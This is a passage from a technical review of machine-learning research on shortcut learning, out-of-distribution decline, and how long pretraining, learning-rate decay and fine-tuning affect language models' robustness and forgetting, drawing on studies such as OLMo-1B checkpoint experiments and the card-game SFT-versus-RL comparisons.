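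where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The lower limit holds because the shortcut part cannot make up for a poor structured part on new data. For the upper limit, the learner could always use the best structured solution alone, at a total cost of at most $\epsilon + \rho$. Whatever it chooses instead cannot cost more, so the penalty on its shortcut part is also at most $\epsilon + \rho$. By assumption, a small penalty means a small effect on the output.

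The loss on the training distribution has a different upper limit: the lowest total of loss and penalty that the shortcut part can reach alone. The training loss can therefore be low even when the structured part is poor. In a worked example, the training loss stays below 0.006 throughout, while the out-of-distribution loss falls from at least 0.81 to at most 0.056 as the structured part improves.

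In this theory, the structured part improves because the model is allowed more reasoning steps, not because training lasts longer. Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to solve polynomial equations, with different limits on the length of its answers. Accuracy on new equations stopped improving at a limit of 256 tokens, while accuracy on a different kind of arithmetic problem kept rising up to 4,096 tokens. Under the tightest limits, the model learned to answer with little intermediate working.

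The weak point is the assumption that the penalties discourage the shortcut more than the general solution, which is the point in dispute. Xue and colleagues hypothesize that weight decay, gradient descent and the limits on change in reinforcement learning often have this effect. They add that their results do not rule out natural-looking shortcuts that regularization barely discourages. Connectivity in the graph example could well be one.

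### A change of data can change the case

A network's place in the table depends on its current training data. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly that place can change. The researchers assigned a texture to each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, overlaid these textures on the photographs, and varied how often the texture matched the object. They then trained the networks further on data in which the texture was a strong cue. In the test images, the texture always belonged to the wrong class.

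After the first stage, networks that had seen matching textures 10% of the time, the chance level, identified 30.5% of the objects correctly, compared with 8.8% for those that had seen matches 75% of the time. One epoch of the shortcut-rich training reduced the first group's accuracy to 4.7% and raised the share of its answers that followed the texture from 7% to 83%. After 48 epochs, every network followed the texture every time.

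This differs from transience in the regression experiments because the training distribution changed. In the first stage, the texture was useless to the networks for which it matched the label only at chance. In the second, it predicted the label very well and was easier to learn than the object. The advantage from the first stage was also modest, since 30.5% is a poor score on CIFAR-10, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to a strongly established general solution.

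The researchers also took networks already trained on other data and fitted only a final classifier to their fixed features. Accuracy on the conflicting images was 56.9% when textures matched at chance level, 44.9% when they matched 75% of the time, and 11.4% when they always matched. Most of the drop came from removing the last exceptions, as in the coloured-border experiments by Truong and Truong. The features were the same in every condition, so the information needed to recognise the object was still there, but the classifier had come to rely on the texture.

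### Predicting a decline from training data alone

If a network's training statistics changed before the network moved to a shortcut, developers could get a warning without an OOD test. *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (Monin, 2026) looked for such a signal in small networks trained to tell the handwritten MNIST digits 0–4 from 5–9. A coloured pixel in the corner of each training image revealed the answer. The OOD test used the same kind of images without the pixel.

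In many runs, accuracy with and without the pixel rose together for a long time before separating, even though a rule that reads one pixel is about as short as a rule can be and this one was always right. Monin does not explain why the networks took so long to rely on the pixel. One possibility is that a single pixel gives a convolutional network a weaker signal at first than pen strokes, which cover many pixels, so the rule may be slow to learn even though it is short to describe.

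Monin recorded nine quantities during training, including the loss, the size of the parameters and the network's confidence. He then fitted a simple statistical model that used the last 100 steps to predict whether a lasting gap of more than five percentage points would open within the next 200. On a balanced set of cases from held-out runs, its predictions were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and for a version that used only how long training had lasted. In runs where no decline occurred, it gave false alarms at about 3% of the points checked, compared with 75% to 82% for a version that used only current values instead of the last 100 steps.

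The signal worked poorly on another type of network, where its accuracy fell to 58%. A version that used only the network's confidence and the spread of its predictions reached 65% there.

This is far from a usable alarm, because Monin needed the OOD test to find out when past runs had declined, and he left out runs that declined too early. The networks were also tiny, and the shortcut worked perfectly on the training data. But the result shows that training statistics can contain some warning of a future decline.

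### What nobody can yet measure

To place a large model in the table, a researcher would need to know the competing solutions, how well each fits the training distribution, and which is simpler for that model. Nobody can yet work out all three for a large language model. Researchers could do it in the small experiments because they had planted the shortcut or had a formula for each solution.

Researchers have no agreed measure of simplicity. Carroll and colleagues use the local learning coefficient, but note that theory does not establish which measure to use for deep learning in general. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* uses the size of compressed files, and Turnbull and Simon use the degree of polynomial terms. These measures can rank the same solutions differently. Truong and Truong describe shortcuts as simpler functions that need larger parameters, because they put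 all the weight on a few features. A network's early bias toward simple functions would favor such a shortcut, while weight decay would penalize it.

Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model has already learned much of the structure that a complex rule needs, which makes the rule easier to learn later. This could help the model learn a good general solution sooner, but presumably also a complex rule that works only on the training distribution. Two models with different pretraining might therefore belong in different rows of the table, even if they are fine-tuned on the same data.

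Their way of measuring a rule's complexity also requires isolating the rule. With digits, they could scramble the colour and the watermark so that only the shape was informative. A disposition such as honesty has no separate place in the input, and nobody knows how to scramble everything else in a language model's training data while leaving honesty intact.

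## Does longer pretraining make language models less adaptable?

Researchers can't yet list the competing solutions inside a large language model, but they can compare checkpoints from different points in its pretraining. Springer and colleagues did this and found that extra pretraining could improve a model and still leave it worse after fine-tuning. Most of the later evidence suggests that the model keeps its general abilities, but further changes to its parameters damage them more easily. Taken alone, the original finding would seem to support the view that long training ends in specialised solutions.

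### Why developers train past the compute-optimal point

The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from a formula for pretraining loss. For a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, it is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that no model can avoid. The other two terms are the extra loss from too few parameters and too little text. Researchers find the constants by fitting the formula to many training runs. Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so with a fixed compute budget, a developer who wants to train on more text has to use a smaller model. As the budget grows, increasing model size and the amount of text at about the same rate gives the lowest loss.

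This calculation leaves out the compute needed to run the model, which is about $2N$ operations per token. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) includes it for models that make several attempts at each problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model half the size can make twice as many attempts with the same compute. Suppose the larger model solves a problem 40% of the time and the smaller one 25%. With two attempts, the smaller model has a 44% chance of solving it. The extra attempts only help if there is a way to recognise the right answer, such as running tests on code.

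Roberts and colleagues fitted their formulas to 106 models with up to 901 million parameters. The formulas predicted that the best models for repeated attempts would be much smaller than the usual compute-optimal rule suggests and would train on far more tokens per parameter. The researchers then trained such models, which beat the compute-optimal ones. The overtrained models were harder to fine-tune but kept their advantage afterward, so the benefits of overtraining can outweigh a loss of adaptability.

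### Better before fine-tuning, worse after it

OLMo-1B is an open language model with about a billion parameters, and its developers published checkpoints from throughout its pretraining. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned these checkpoints on two datasets for training assistants, Anthropic-HH and TULU. For each checkpoint, they tried several learning rates and kept the one that worked best on the fine-tuning task.

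Before fine-tuning, the model improved with more pretraining on every benchmark tested. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It also scored about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions, and lower on other tests of reasoning and common sense. Overall, it performed only as well after fine-tuning as a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens, half as many.

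The decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 125 times the compute-optimal amount, and it depended on the task. When the researchers fine-tuned the checkpoints to answer questions about images, scores on that task kept rising with more pretraining. But the longer-trained checkpoints lost more of their other abilities, and they scored lower than earlier ones on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

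Springer and colleagues did not see the effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 2,500 when the smaller model began to decline. If the decline depends on this ratio, the larger model would need about 17.5 trillion tokens to reach the same point, but the researchers did not establish that it does.

The OLMo-1B comparison also has a confounder. All the checkpoints came from one training run in which the developers gradually lowered the learning rate, so later checkpoints had been trained on more text and had also reached a lower learning rate.

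### Growing sensitivity to change

To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained separate models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. At 128 billion tokens, the 30-million-parameter model was trained on more than 4,000 tokens per parameter.

They first added random noise to the finished models' parameters and measured how much worse the models became at predicting web text. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with more pretraining, an effect they call "progressive sensitivity". Early in pretraining, a model improves faster than the damage from noise grows, so even the noisy version gets better. Later, the damage grows faster than the model improves, and the noisy version gets worse. This turning point comes sooner with more noise.

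Fine-tuning had a similar effect when the researchers used a fixed learning rate. A lower rate reduced the damage but sometimes left the model worse at the new task, so the researchers also tested the rate that worked best on each task. Even then, models pretrained for long enough became worse at predicting web text after fine-tuning on maths problems, computer code and two of the classification tasks. In two classification tasks, longer pretraining eventually reduced performance on the task itself too.

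A developer may never see the problem if the best learning rate for fine-tuning falls quickly enough as pretraining gets longer, because smaller changes to the model's weights then offset its greater sensitivity to them. If the best rate stays the same, performance can suffer on both the new task and the model's earlier abilities.

### Why features learned late might break first

Springer and colleagues also studied a network of two linear layers, which is simple enough to analyse exactly. Its task consists of several independent features, each with a strength $\sigma$. The network learns the features in order from strongest to weakest, and learning each one reduces the loss by $\sigma^2$.

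Each feature also gives noise another way to do harm, because the weights in one layer multiply any noise in the other. If the layers have width $d$ and the noise has variance $\gamma^2$, a learned feature adds about $2d\gamma^2\sigma$ to the loss of the noisy network. The net change from learning it is

$$2d\gamma^2\sigma - \sigma^2 = \sigma\,(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma)$$

A feature therefore improves the noisy network only if its strength is above $2d\gamma^2$. For example, if the width $d$ is 100 and the noise variance $\gamma^2$ is 0.0025, the threshold is 0.5.

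| Feature strength, in the order learned | Loss removed by learning it | Loss added by noise | Net change in the noisy network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.2 | +0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.1 | +0.06 |

Without noise, the network keeps improving throughout pretraining because every feature it learns helps. With noise, it performs best after learning the second feature and gets worse with each later one.

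The argument for fine-tuning is similar. Suppose a feature has strength $s$ in the pretraining task and $r$ in the new task. If pretraining stops before the network learns the feature, fine-tuning leaves its strength at zero, which adds $s^2$ to the loss on the pretraining task. If the network has already learned the feature, fine-tuning can move its strength to $r$, which adds $(r-s)^2$ instead. When $r$ is more than twice $s$, the network with longer pretraining ends up worse at the pretraining task.

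But the less-trained network avoids this damage only because it cannot learn the feature during fine-tuning, which leaves it worse at the new task. This part of the theory can explain why a model forgets old abilities after long pretraining, but not why OLMo-1B also became worse at following instructions, the skill that fine-tuning was meant to teach. Springer and colleagues prove that a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model delays the damage, but it also limits how well the network learns the new task.

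### The role of the learning rate

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining because this reduces the loss. Several later studies suggest that this decay causes much of the fragility.

A single parameter $w$ with loss $\frac{1}{2}hw^2$ shows why longer pretraining might make a model less adaptable. Here $h$ is the curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises on either side of the minimum. With learning rate $\eta$, each training step multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta h$. If $h$ is greater than $2/\eta$, each step overshoots the minimum and leaves $w$ further from it than before. Training can therefore settle only where the curvature is below $2/\eta$, and halving the learning rate doubles this limit. The limit is only approximate in large models, but lower learning rates still allow training to enter sharper regions, where the loss rises more steeply when the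 parameters change.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use the same idea to estimate how much a model forgets. If fine-tuning changes the parameters by $\Delta$, the pretraining loss rises by approximately

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature in the direction of the change. A model can therefore forget more because fine-tuning moves it further or because the loss surface around it is sharper.

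Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, measured sharpness in the published checkpoints of five language models. Two of them, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion), had trained at a constant learning rate before a final decay. Their sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the decay began. The researchers also fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints, and forgetting jumped at the same point in pretraining. If the amount of training text were the main cause, forgetting should have risen steadily throughout the constant phase.

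They also fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters at different learning rates and found that, at the same training loss, models trained at lower rates kept more of their general abilities. Measurements on OLMo-1B suggest this is because smaller steps reach the same loss with less change to the model's internal representations. Doubling the step size roughly doubled that change but less than doubled the reduction in loss. Starting from a sharper checkpoint had much the same effect as using a higher rate.

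Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence linking decay to sharpness is correlational. They also compared models by their loss on the fine-tuning examples, so their results don't show which rate gives the best balance between new and old abilities on unseen examples.

### Is it the decay or the amount of text?

Tests of quantization provide evidence from larger models. Quantization stores a model's parameters with fewer bits, which slightly alters all of them. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) examined checkpoints of models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In SmolLM3, the damage from quantization grew early, stayed roughly constant for about 10 trillion tokens, then rose sharply when the learning rate fell.

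They also trained their own 160-million-parameter model and lowered the learning rate after different amounts of text, from about 10 to 100 billion tokens. Quantization did similar damage in every case. When they used a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually over most of a run, the damage grew with the amount of text. They argue that earlier studies mistook an effect of the learning-rate schedule for an effect of more data.

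Springer and colleagues trained their small models with a cosine learning rate schedule. Every run ended at a learning rate of zero, but the longer runs spent more steps at low rates. The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate the effect of more text from the effect of more time at a low learning rate.

The amount of training text may still have some effect of its own. In a 70-million-parameter model, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that quantization damage grew slowly with more text even when the learning rate stayed constant until a final decay. Quantization also changes a model differently than fine-tuning does, so robustness to one does not necessarily mean robustness to the other.

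In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested the remedy by leaving out the decay. The table shows the difference in average benchmark score, in points, between their models and the best of several models trained with decay.

| Model trained without decay | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −1.7 | +0.3 |
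| 8 billion parameters | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| The same, plus 500 billion tokens of selected data | −0.3 | +1.4 |

The models trained without decay performed worse before fine-tuning but better after it. The gains are small, but the reversal appears at both model sizes and in training on about 100 times the compute-optimal amount of text. In the 1-billion-parameter models, decay made the loss surface two to three times as sharp. Yano and colleagues did not fine-tune a series of checkpoints pretrained on different amounts of text, so their results don't show whether pretraining without decay can continue indefinitely without harm.

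### Pretraining for a flatter loss surface

Watts and colleagues tried to reduce sharpness directly with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the parameters a short distance in a direction that raises the loss. It calculates the correction needed there, then applies it to the original parameters. This favours solutions where nearby parameter values also give low loss.

The models had 20 to 150 million parameters and were pretrained on up to 192 billion tokens. In one 60-million-parameter model, fine-tuning on computer code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 after ordinary pretraining but by only 0.1 after pretraining with SAM, although both versions learned the code equally well. SAM's advantage grew with the amount of pretraining. It also remained among models with the same pretraining loss, so SAM did not help only by slowing pretraining.

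Models trained with ordinary pretraining eventually forgot more as their pretraining loss fell, but models trained with SAM kept benefiting from longer pretraining, at least up to the amounts tested. So long pretraining doesn't have to make a model worse after fine-tuning. Higher peak learning rates and shorter decay periods also reduced forgetting, though they sometimes raised the pretraining loss slightly.

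SAM roughly doubles the computation needed for each training step, so Watts and colleagues also tried using it only near the end of pretraining. They took a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model that had been pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, then trained it on another 50 billion with either SAM or the standard method. The SAM version was slightly weaker at first, with an average score of 42.9 against 43.2. But it lost 31% less performance after fine-tuning on one set of maths problems, 22% less on another and 35% less on general instructions. It also lost 40% less when quantized to four bits. It showed no advantage after fine-tuning on music data, and the researchers don't know why.

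Curvature also only partly explains the forgetting. The curvature-based estimate usually predicted more forgetting than occurred, and it was less accurate for models with more pretraining. Fine-tuning may often move very sharp models so far that the curvature at their starting point no longer describes the loss surface around them.

### Moving gradually into fine-tuning

Developers can also reduce the damage after pretraining has finished. Fine-tuning usually replaces the broad pretraining data with a narrow dataset all at once. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, made this change gradual by training on a mixture of the two losses:

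$$J_{\alpha} = (1-\alpha)\,J_{\text{pretraining}} + \alpha\,J_{\text{fine-tuning}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a set number of steps, and then standard fine-tuning continues. Early updates therefore train the model to keep predicting ordinary text well while it begins to learn the new task.

They repeated the OLMo-1B experiment on checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining, using Anthropic-HH and a version of TULU. For each checkpoint, they compared an abrupt switch, a gradual switch and constant replay, which mixes in a fixed share of pretraining data throughout fine-tuning. They ran each method three times at three learning rates and measured instruction following and average performance on five general benchmarks.

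Longer pretraining lowered performance with the abrupt switch, as Springer and colleagues had found, but performance stayed level or improved with the gradual switch. Constant replay also reduced the damage. The best single result on TULU came from the checkpoint with the most pretraining, using the gradual switch, so the extra pretraining had not removed that checkpoint's ability to reach a good result.

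Experiments on image classifiers suggest how a gradual switch helps. Patil and colleagues trained a network on a sequence of tasks that used the same images but with the pixels in a different order each time. In principle, the network could undo each new order by changing only its first layer. The gradual switch came close to this, whereas the abrupt switch also altered what later layers did. Whether the same happens in language models is unknown.

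The method requires the pretraining data or similar data, which many people who fine-tune published models don't have. It also takes more compute at the start and can hinder learning if the transition lasts too long.

### Seeing the fine-tuning data early

A developer who knows what a model will later need to learn can include some of that material in pretraining. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, tested whether this makes the resulting ability harder to erase. They first pretrained a 135-million-parameter model on about 10 billion tokens of web text, then trained it on a target dataset, such as text about music, and finally fine-tuned it on something else, such as chemistry. They varied how much of the target dataset they also included in pretraining, from none to one full pass.

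After the second stage, the amount of music seen during pretraining made almost no difference to the model's loss on the music data, because every version had trained until it stopped improving. The difference appeared only after the last stage, on chemistry, when the versions that had seen more music during pretraining had forgotten less of it.

Those versions had also seen more music in total. The researchers therefore ran another comparison in which every model saw the music data once, divided in different proportions between the first two stages. Saving all of it for the second stage gave the best results immediately after that stage, but after the chemistry stage, the best results came from splitting the music data between pretraining and the second stage. Similar benefits appeared with instructions as the target dataset and in models with a billion parameters.

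Feng and colleagues explain this with another two-layer linear network. In their model, early exposure lets the network build features that only the target data use. The last stage of training doesn't involve these features, so it doesn't change them. Without early exposure, the network has to learn the target task by altering features it shares with other tasks, and later training can overwrite those changes. The proof assumes that a network cannot build a feature after pretraining if the feature was absent to start with. That holds in this linear network, but probably not fully in a language model.

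These experiments tested what happens to an ability after a later round of training, but did not vary the length of pretraining. The models were also trained on only about 74 tokens per parameter, far fewer than the extremely overtrained OLMo-1B. The results therefore suggest a possible way to protect against forgetting, but don't show that it would prevent catastrophic overtraining. The same approach might make safety training more durable, though Feng and colleagues tested it only on music and instructions.

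### Independent tests and larger models

In *EvoLM*, an independent test, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models, mostly with 1 or 4 billion parameters, and completed the learning-rate decay in every run. Before fine-tuning, the models kept improving with more text, but the gains were small beyond about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter.

They then trained 1-billion-parameter models further on maths text, followed by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths problems. The table shows the percentage of problems these models solved when their general pretraining had lasted 160 or 320 billion tokens. The other reasoning tasks involved code, logic, tables and common sense.

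| Test | 160 billion tokens | 320 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, one answer | 17.5 | 20.1 |
| Maths, most common of 16 answers | 22.5 | 25.0 |
| Maths, at least one of 16 correct | 45.1 | 49.0 |
| Other reasoning, one answer | 28.2 | 28.3 |
| Other reasoning, most common of 16 answers | 31.6 | 29.9 |
| Other reasoning, at least one of 16 correct | 64.9 | 62.6 |

More pretraining helped with maths, the subject of the later training. On the other tasks, single-answer scores didn't change and scores based on 16 answers fell by only about two points, so the support for catastrophic overtraining is weak. Still, the decline appeared in models whose learning-rate decay was complete, and at a much lower ratio of tokens to parameters than in OLMo-1B.

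There is good evidence that larger models also become more fragile with longer pretraining, but less evidence that they end up worse after fine-tuning. The sharpness measurements cover models of up to 8 billion parameters and the quantization measurements up to 32 billion, while the clearest cases of worse results after fine-tuning still come from models of about a billion. Greater fragility doesn't always mean a worse final result, because a model can forget more than an earlier checkpoint and still perform better if it started far enough ahead.

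Without fine-tuning, models keep improving for a very long time. *ZGCM-1* (2026) tracked 54 checkpoints of one model between 0.04 and 4.19 trillion tokens. Late in this run, scores were still rising on programming and the harder maths benchmarks. They rose 7 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and nearly 15 on a set of maths word problems, though that set had only 50 items.

### Fragile parameters and learned shortcuts

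The regression networks that came to rely on their task list failed on new tasks without any further changes to their parameters. By contrast, the OLMo-1B checkpoint with the most pretraining was the best on every benchmark before fine-tuning, and its disadvantage appeared only after fine-tuning changed its parameters.

The kind of damage also points to fragility rather than shortcuts. When Springer and colleagues added random noise to their small models, the models became worse at predicting web text, the distribution they were trained on, where a shortcut should still work. Random noise also contains no examples from which a model could learn a new shortcut, so the growing damage must come from how the model stores what it has already learned.

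Sharpness also differs from complexity as the LLC measures it. In Levine's one-parameter example, replacing the loss $w^2$ with $hw^2$ makes the surface $h$ times as sharp but leaves the LLC at 1/2. A model can therefore become much sharper without becoming more complex in the sense Carroll and colleagues use to explain the shift to specialised solutions.

The term "OOD" can hide this distinction. In most of these studies, it refers to abilities outside the fine-tuning dataset, many of which the model already had after pretraining. A drop in those scores shows that the model lost abilities during fine-tuning, but not that longer pretraining had made those abilities depend on narrower cues. This drop also differs from the OOD forgetting that Jin and colleagues describe, which develops as fine-tuning itself continues.

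The two problems could still be connected. In the linear theory, the features that break most easily are the weak ones that the network learns last, and in a language model some of these might be details peculiar to web text. None of the experiments tested this, and rising benchmark scores don't rule it out, because standard benchmarks may share the same peculiarities. A direct test would compare unmodified checkpoints from a very long pretraining run on cases where a general rule and a shortcut that works on web text give different answers. If later checkpoints gave the shortcut's answer more often, pretraining itself would have made the model more specialised.

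## Does fine-tuning on one task wear away wider ability?

Catastrophic overtraining depends on how long pretraining lasts, but fine-tuning the same pretrained model for too long can also reduce its wider ability. The clearest example is the out-of-distribution (OOD) forgetting that Jin and colleagues found, in which OOD accuracy peaks early in supervised fine-tuning and then declines. Later experiments suggest that narrow training data causes much of this decline, and in some fine-tuning runs longer training improves wider ability instead.

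### A card game with a changed rule

In the game, the model gets four playing cards and must write a formula that uses each card's value once and equals 24. The prompt gives the values of the jack, queen and king, which are all 10 in training but 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test. With the cards 1, 3, king and 6, for example, 10 × 3 − 6 ÷ 1 works under the training rule, and 6 × (13 − 1) ÷ 3 works under the test rule.

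Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen-2.5-7B. Llama had learned the answer format by checkpoint 50, but its out-of-distribution accuracy kept rising until checkpoint 140 and then fell. The researchers attribute the continued rise to better arithmetic.

The usual check for overfitting misses this decline because the held-out hands follow the training rule. A model that always assumes 10 can give the same answers on those hands as a model that reads the rule in the prompt.

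Even the loss on OOD hands would have been a poor way to tell when OOD accuracy peaked, because it started rising after about checkpoint 50, while accuracy was still improving. The model was writing the wrong card values more often, which raised the loss, but when it got the values right, it was more likely than before to find a correct formula. To find the peak, the researchers had to let the model play whole games and check its answers.

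Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, report the same pattern in the same two models.

| Model | OOD accuracy at the peak | End of supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 17.52% | 8.97% | 15.38% |
| Qwen | 19.67% | 17.09% | 19.66% |

The two papers share a first author, so the second is not independent confirmation. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 234 hands, the number used in the main study. If so, Qwen went from 46 correct hands to 40 and back to 46, which could easily be chance, since a score near 18% on 234 hands has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. Llama's drop from 41 correct hands to 21 is more convincing, but the researchers picked the peak by looking at the OOD results, which tends to exaggerate it.

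### Ignoring the stated rule

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found a similar rise and fall in the card game and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Accuracy under changed instructions usually rose briefly during fine-tuning and then fell to almost zero, although Qwen kept some of its accuracy in the card game.

To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers built a "fake" test in which the prompt stated a new rule but the scoring still used the old one. Llama got 68% on the fake version of the card game, close to its 71% on ordinary hands. It could still play by the old rule but was ignoring the new one in the prompt.

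They then changed the training data. In some runs, the value of the face cards varied between examples. In others, the target answers included step-by-step reasoning. The table shows Llama's accuracy on two new rules.

| Training | Face cards all worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only, one rule | 0% | 0% |
| Answers only, varied rules | 64% | 6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, one rule | 91% | 86% |
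| Step-by-step reasoning, varied rules | 93% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief fine-tuning | 87% | 76% |

Varying the rule taught the model to read the rule, but didn't help much with card values above 10, which never appeared in training. The OOD test that Jin and colleagues used therefore requires a model both to follow a new rule and to calculate with unfamiliar numbers. Reasoning examples helped with both in the card game, though in Sokoban the models also needed varied instructions. These examples came from another model already trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks, so the results don't show that supervised fine-tuning can succeed without reinforcement learning.

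As in the earlier grammar and graph examples, two rules fit the training data equally well, so the loss doesn't penalize the model if it stops using the card values in the prompt. When those values vary during training, the rule that uses them fits better.

### Does reinforcement learning generalize better?

The card game comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL). Both started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, which had an out-of-distribution accuracy of 11.5%. With the same amount of computation, more SFT lowered this to 3.4%, while RL raised it to 15.0%. In a navigation task, the model was trained to give compass directions and tested with "left" and "right". Its accuracy per step started at 80.8%, then fell to 1.3% with SFT and rose to 91.8% with RL.

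Jin and colleagues reproduced the finding that models have better out-of-distribution accuracy after reinforcement learning than at the end of supervised fine-tuning. But on all three of their tasks, an earlier supervised checkpoint was more accurate than the model after reinforcement learning. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly restores what supervised fine-tuning has damaged.

With Llama, reinforcement learning improved OOD accuracy only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200. Jin and colleagues think reinforcement learning needs a mix of successes and failures. If a model solves a hand with probability $p$ and gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the variance of the reward is $p(1-p)$. That is 0.25 when the model solves half the hands but less than 0.05 when it solves 95%, because most attempts then earn the same reward, which leaves little to compare.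 For Llama, the useful range was an in-distribution accuracy of roughly 40% to 80%.

They tested Qwen at 16 checkpoints, six of which appear below.

| Checkpoint | In-distribution accuracy before RL | OOD accuracy before RL | OOD accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1% | 19.7% | 16.7% |
| 400 | 32.5% | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| 800 | 46.6% | 14.1% | 19.7% |
| 1,100 | 57.3% | 13.7% | 16.2% |
| 1,300 | 60.7% | 17.9% | 8.5% |
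| 1,600 | 67.5% | 12.8% | 9.8% |

Reinforcement learning helped at all eight checkpoints from 400 to 1,100 and hurt at the other eight. Its best result only matched the early peak. These figures are good evidence that the starting checkpoint matters, but weaker evidence of steady forgetting, because out-of-distribution accuracy before reinforcement learning was back to almost 18% at checkpoint 1,300.

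Many hands of cards have several correct formulas. Supervised fine-tuning makes the formula in the training data more likely at the expense of all the others, whereas reinforcement learning rewards any formula that works. Jin and colleagues think this difference helps explain why reinforcement learning restores some of the lost ability. However, the rewards still follow the training rule, so they can't directly teach the new card values.

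Reinforcement learning can also do harm without prior supervised fine-tuning. After 400 steps, Qwen-2.5-7B's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 33.9 to 15.2, and its safety score from 74.5 to 6.5.

### Rotating singular vectors

Jin and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. Each layer contains matrices of parameters, and any such matrix can be written as

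$$W = U\Sigma V^\top$$

Each column of $V$ is a direction in the layer's input. The matrix scales the input along that direction by an entry of $\Sigma$, called a singular value, and sends the result along the matching output direction in $U$. The columns of $U$ and $V$ are called singular vectors.

The singular values barely changed during fine-tuning, and resetting them to their values when out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy peaked made almost no difference. Resetting the singular vectors had a much larger effect. In Llama, resetting them in the first ten and last five layers recovered some OOD accuracy, while Qwen's OOD accuracy changed little.

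This is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the singular values stay almost constant, nearly any change to the matrix, useful or harmful, has to appear as a rotation of its singular vectors, so resetting all the vectors nearly restores the old matrix. Jin and colleagues say that their analysis is not a complete causal account.

A stronger test is to limit the rotation during training. They did this by changing each parameter update $G$ to

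$$\tilde{G} = (I - U_kU_k^\top)\,G\,(I - V_kV_k^\top)$$

where $U_k$ and $V_k$ contain the $k$ directions with the largest singular values. The formula removes the parts of the update that involve those directions. At checkpoint 800 of the card game, OOD accuracy was 11.5% with this protection and 6.0% without it, and in-distribution accuracy was slightly higher too. But by checkpoint 1,200, OOD accuracy was down to 7.7% even with protection, compared with 4.7% without. The method slowed the forgetting but did not stop it.

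### The test on public benchmarks

Jin and colleagues also tested whether the pattern extends beyond such tasks. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on Open-R1, a public collection of reasoning examples, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on maths problems. They counted six maths benchmarks as in-distribution and six others as OOD. The table gives both averages and three of the OOD scores.

| Test | OOD peak | End of supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
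|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution average | 59.68 | 62.47 | 62.87 |
| OOD average | 55.26 | 51.11 | 54.64 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 61.37 | 52.13 | 52.31 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 66.96 | 59.50 | 65.20 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 67.14 | 65.71 | 71.43 |

Reinforcement learning recovered about 85% of the loss in the average out-of-distribution score, but recovery varied widely between tests. Instruction following barely recovered, while MMLU-Pro ended above its earlier score. In a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model, only about 36% of the loss in the average was recovered.

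In this experiment, OOD performance was highest before any fine-tuning, whereas in the card game it rose before it fell. The model was losing abilities it already had, which is ordinary catastrophic forgetting.

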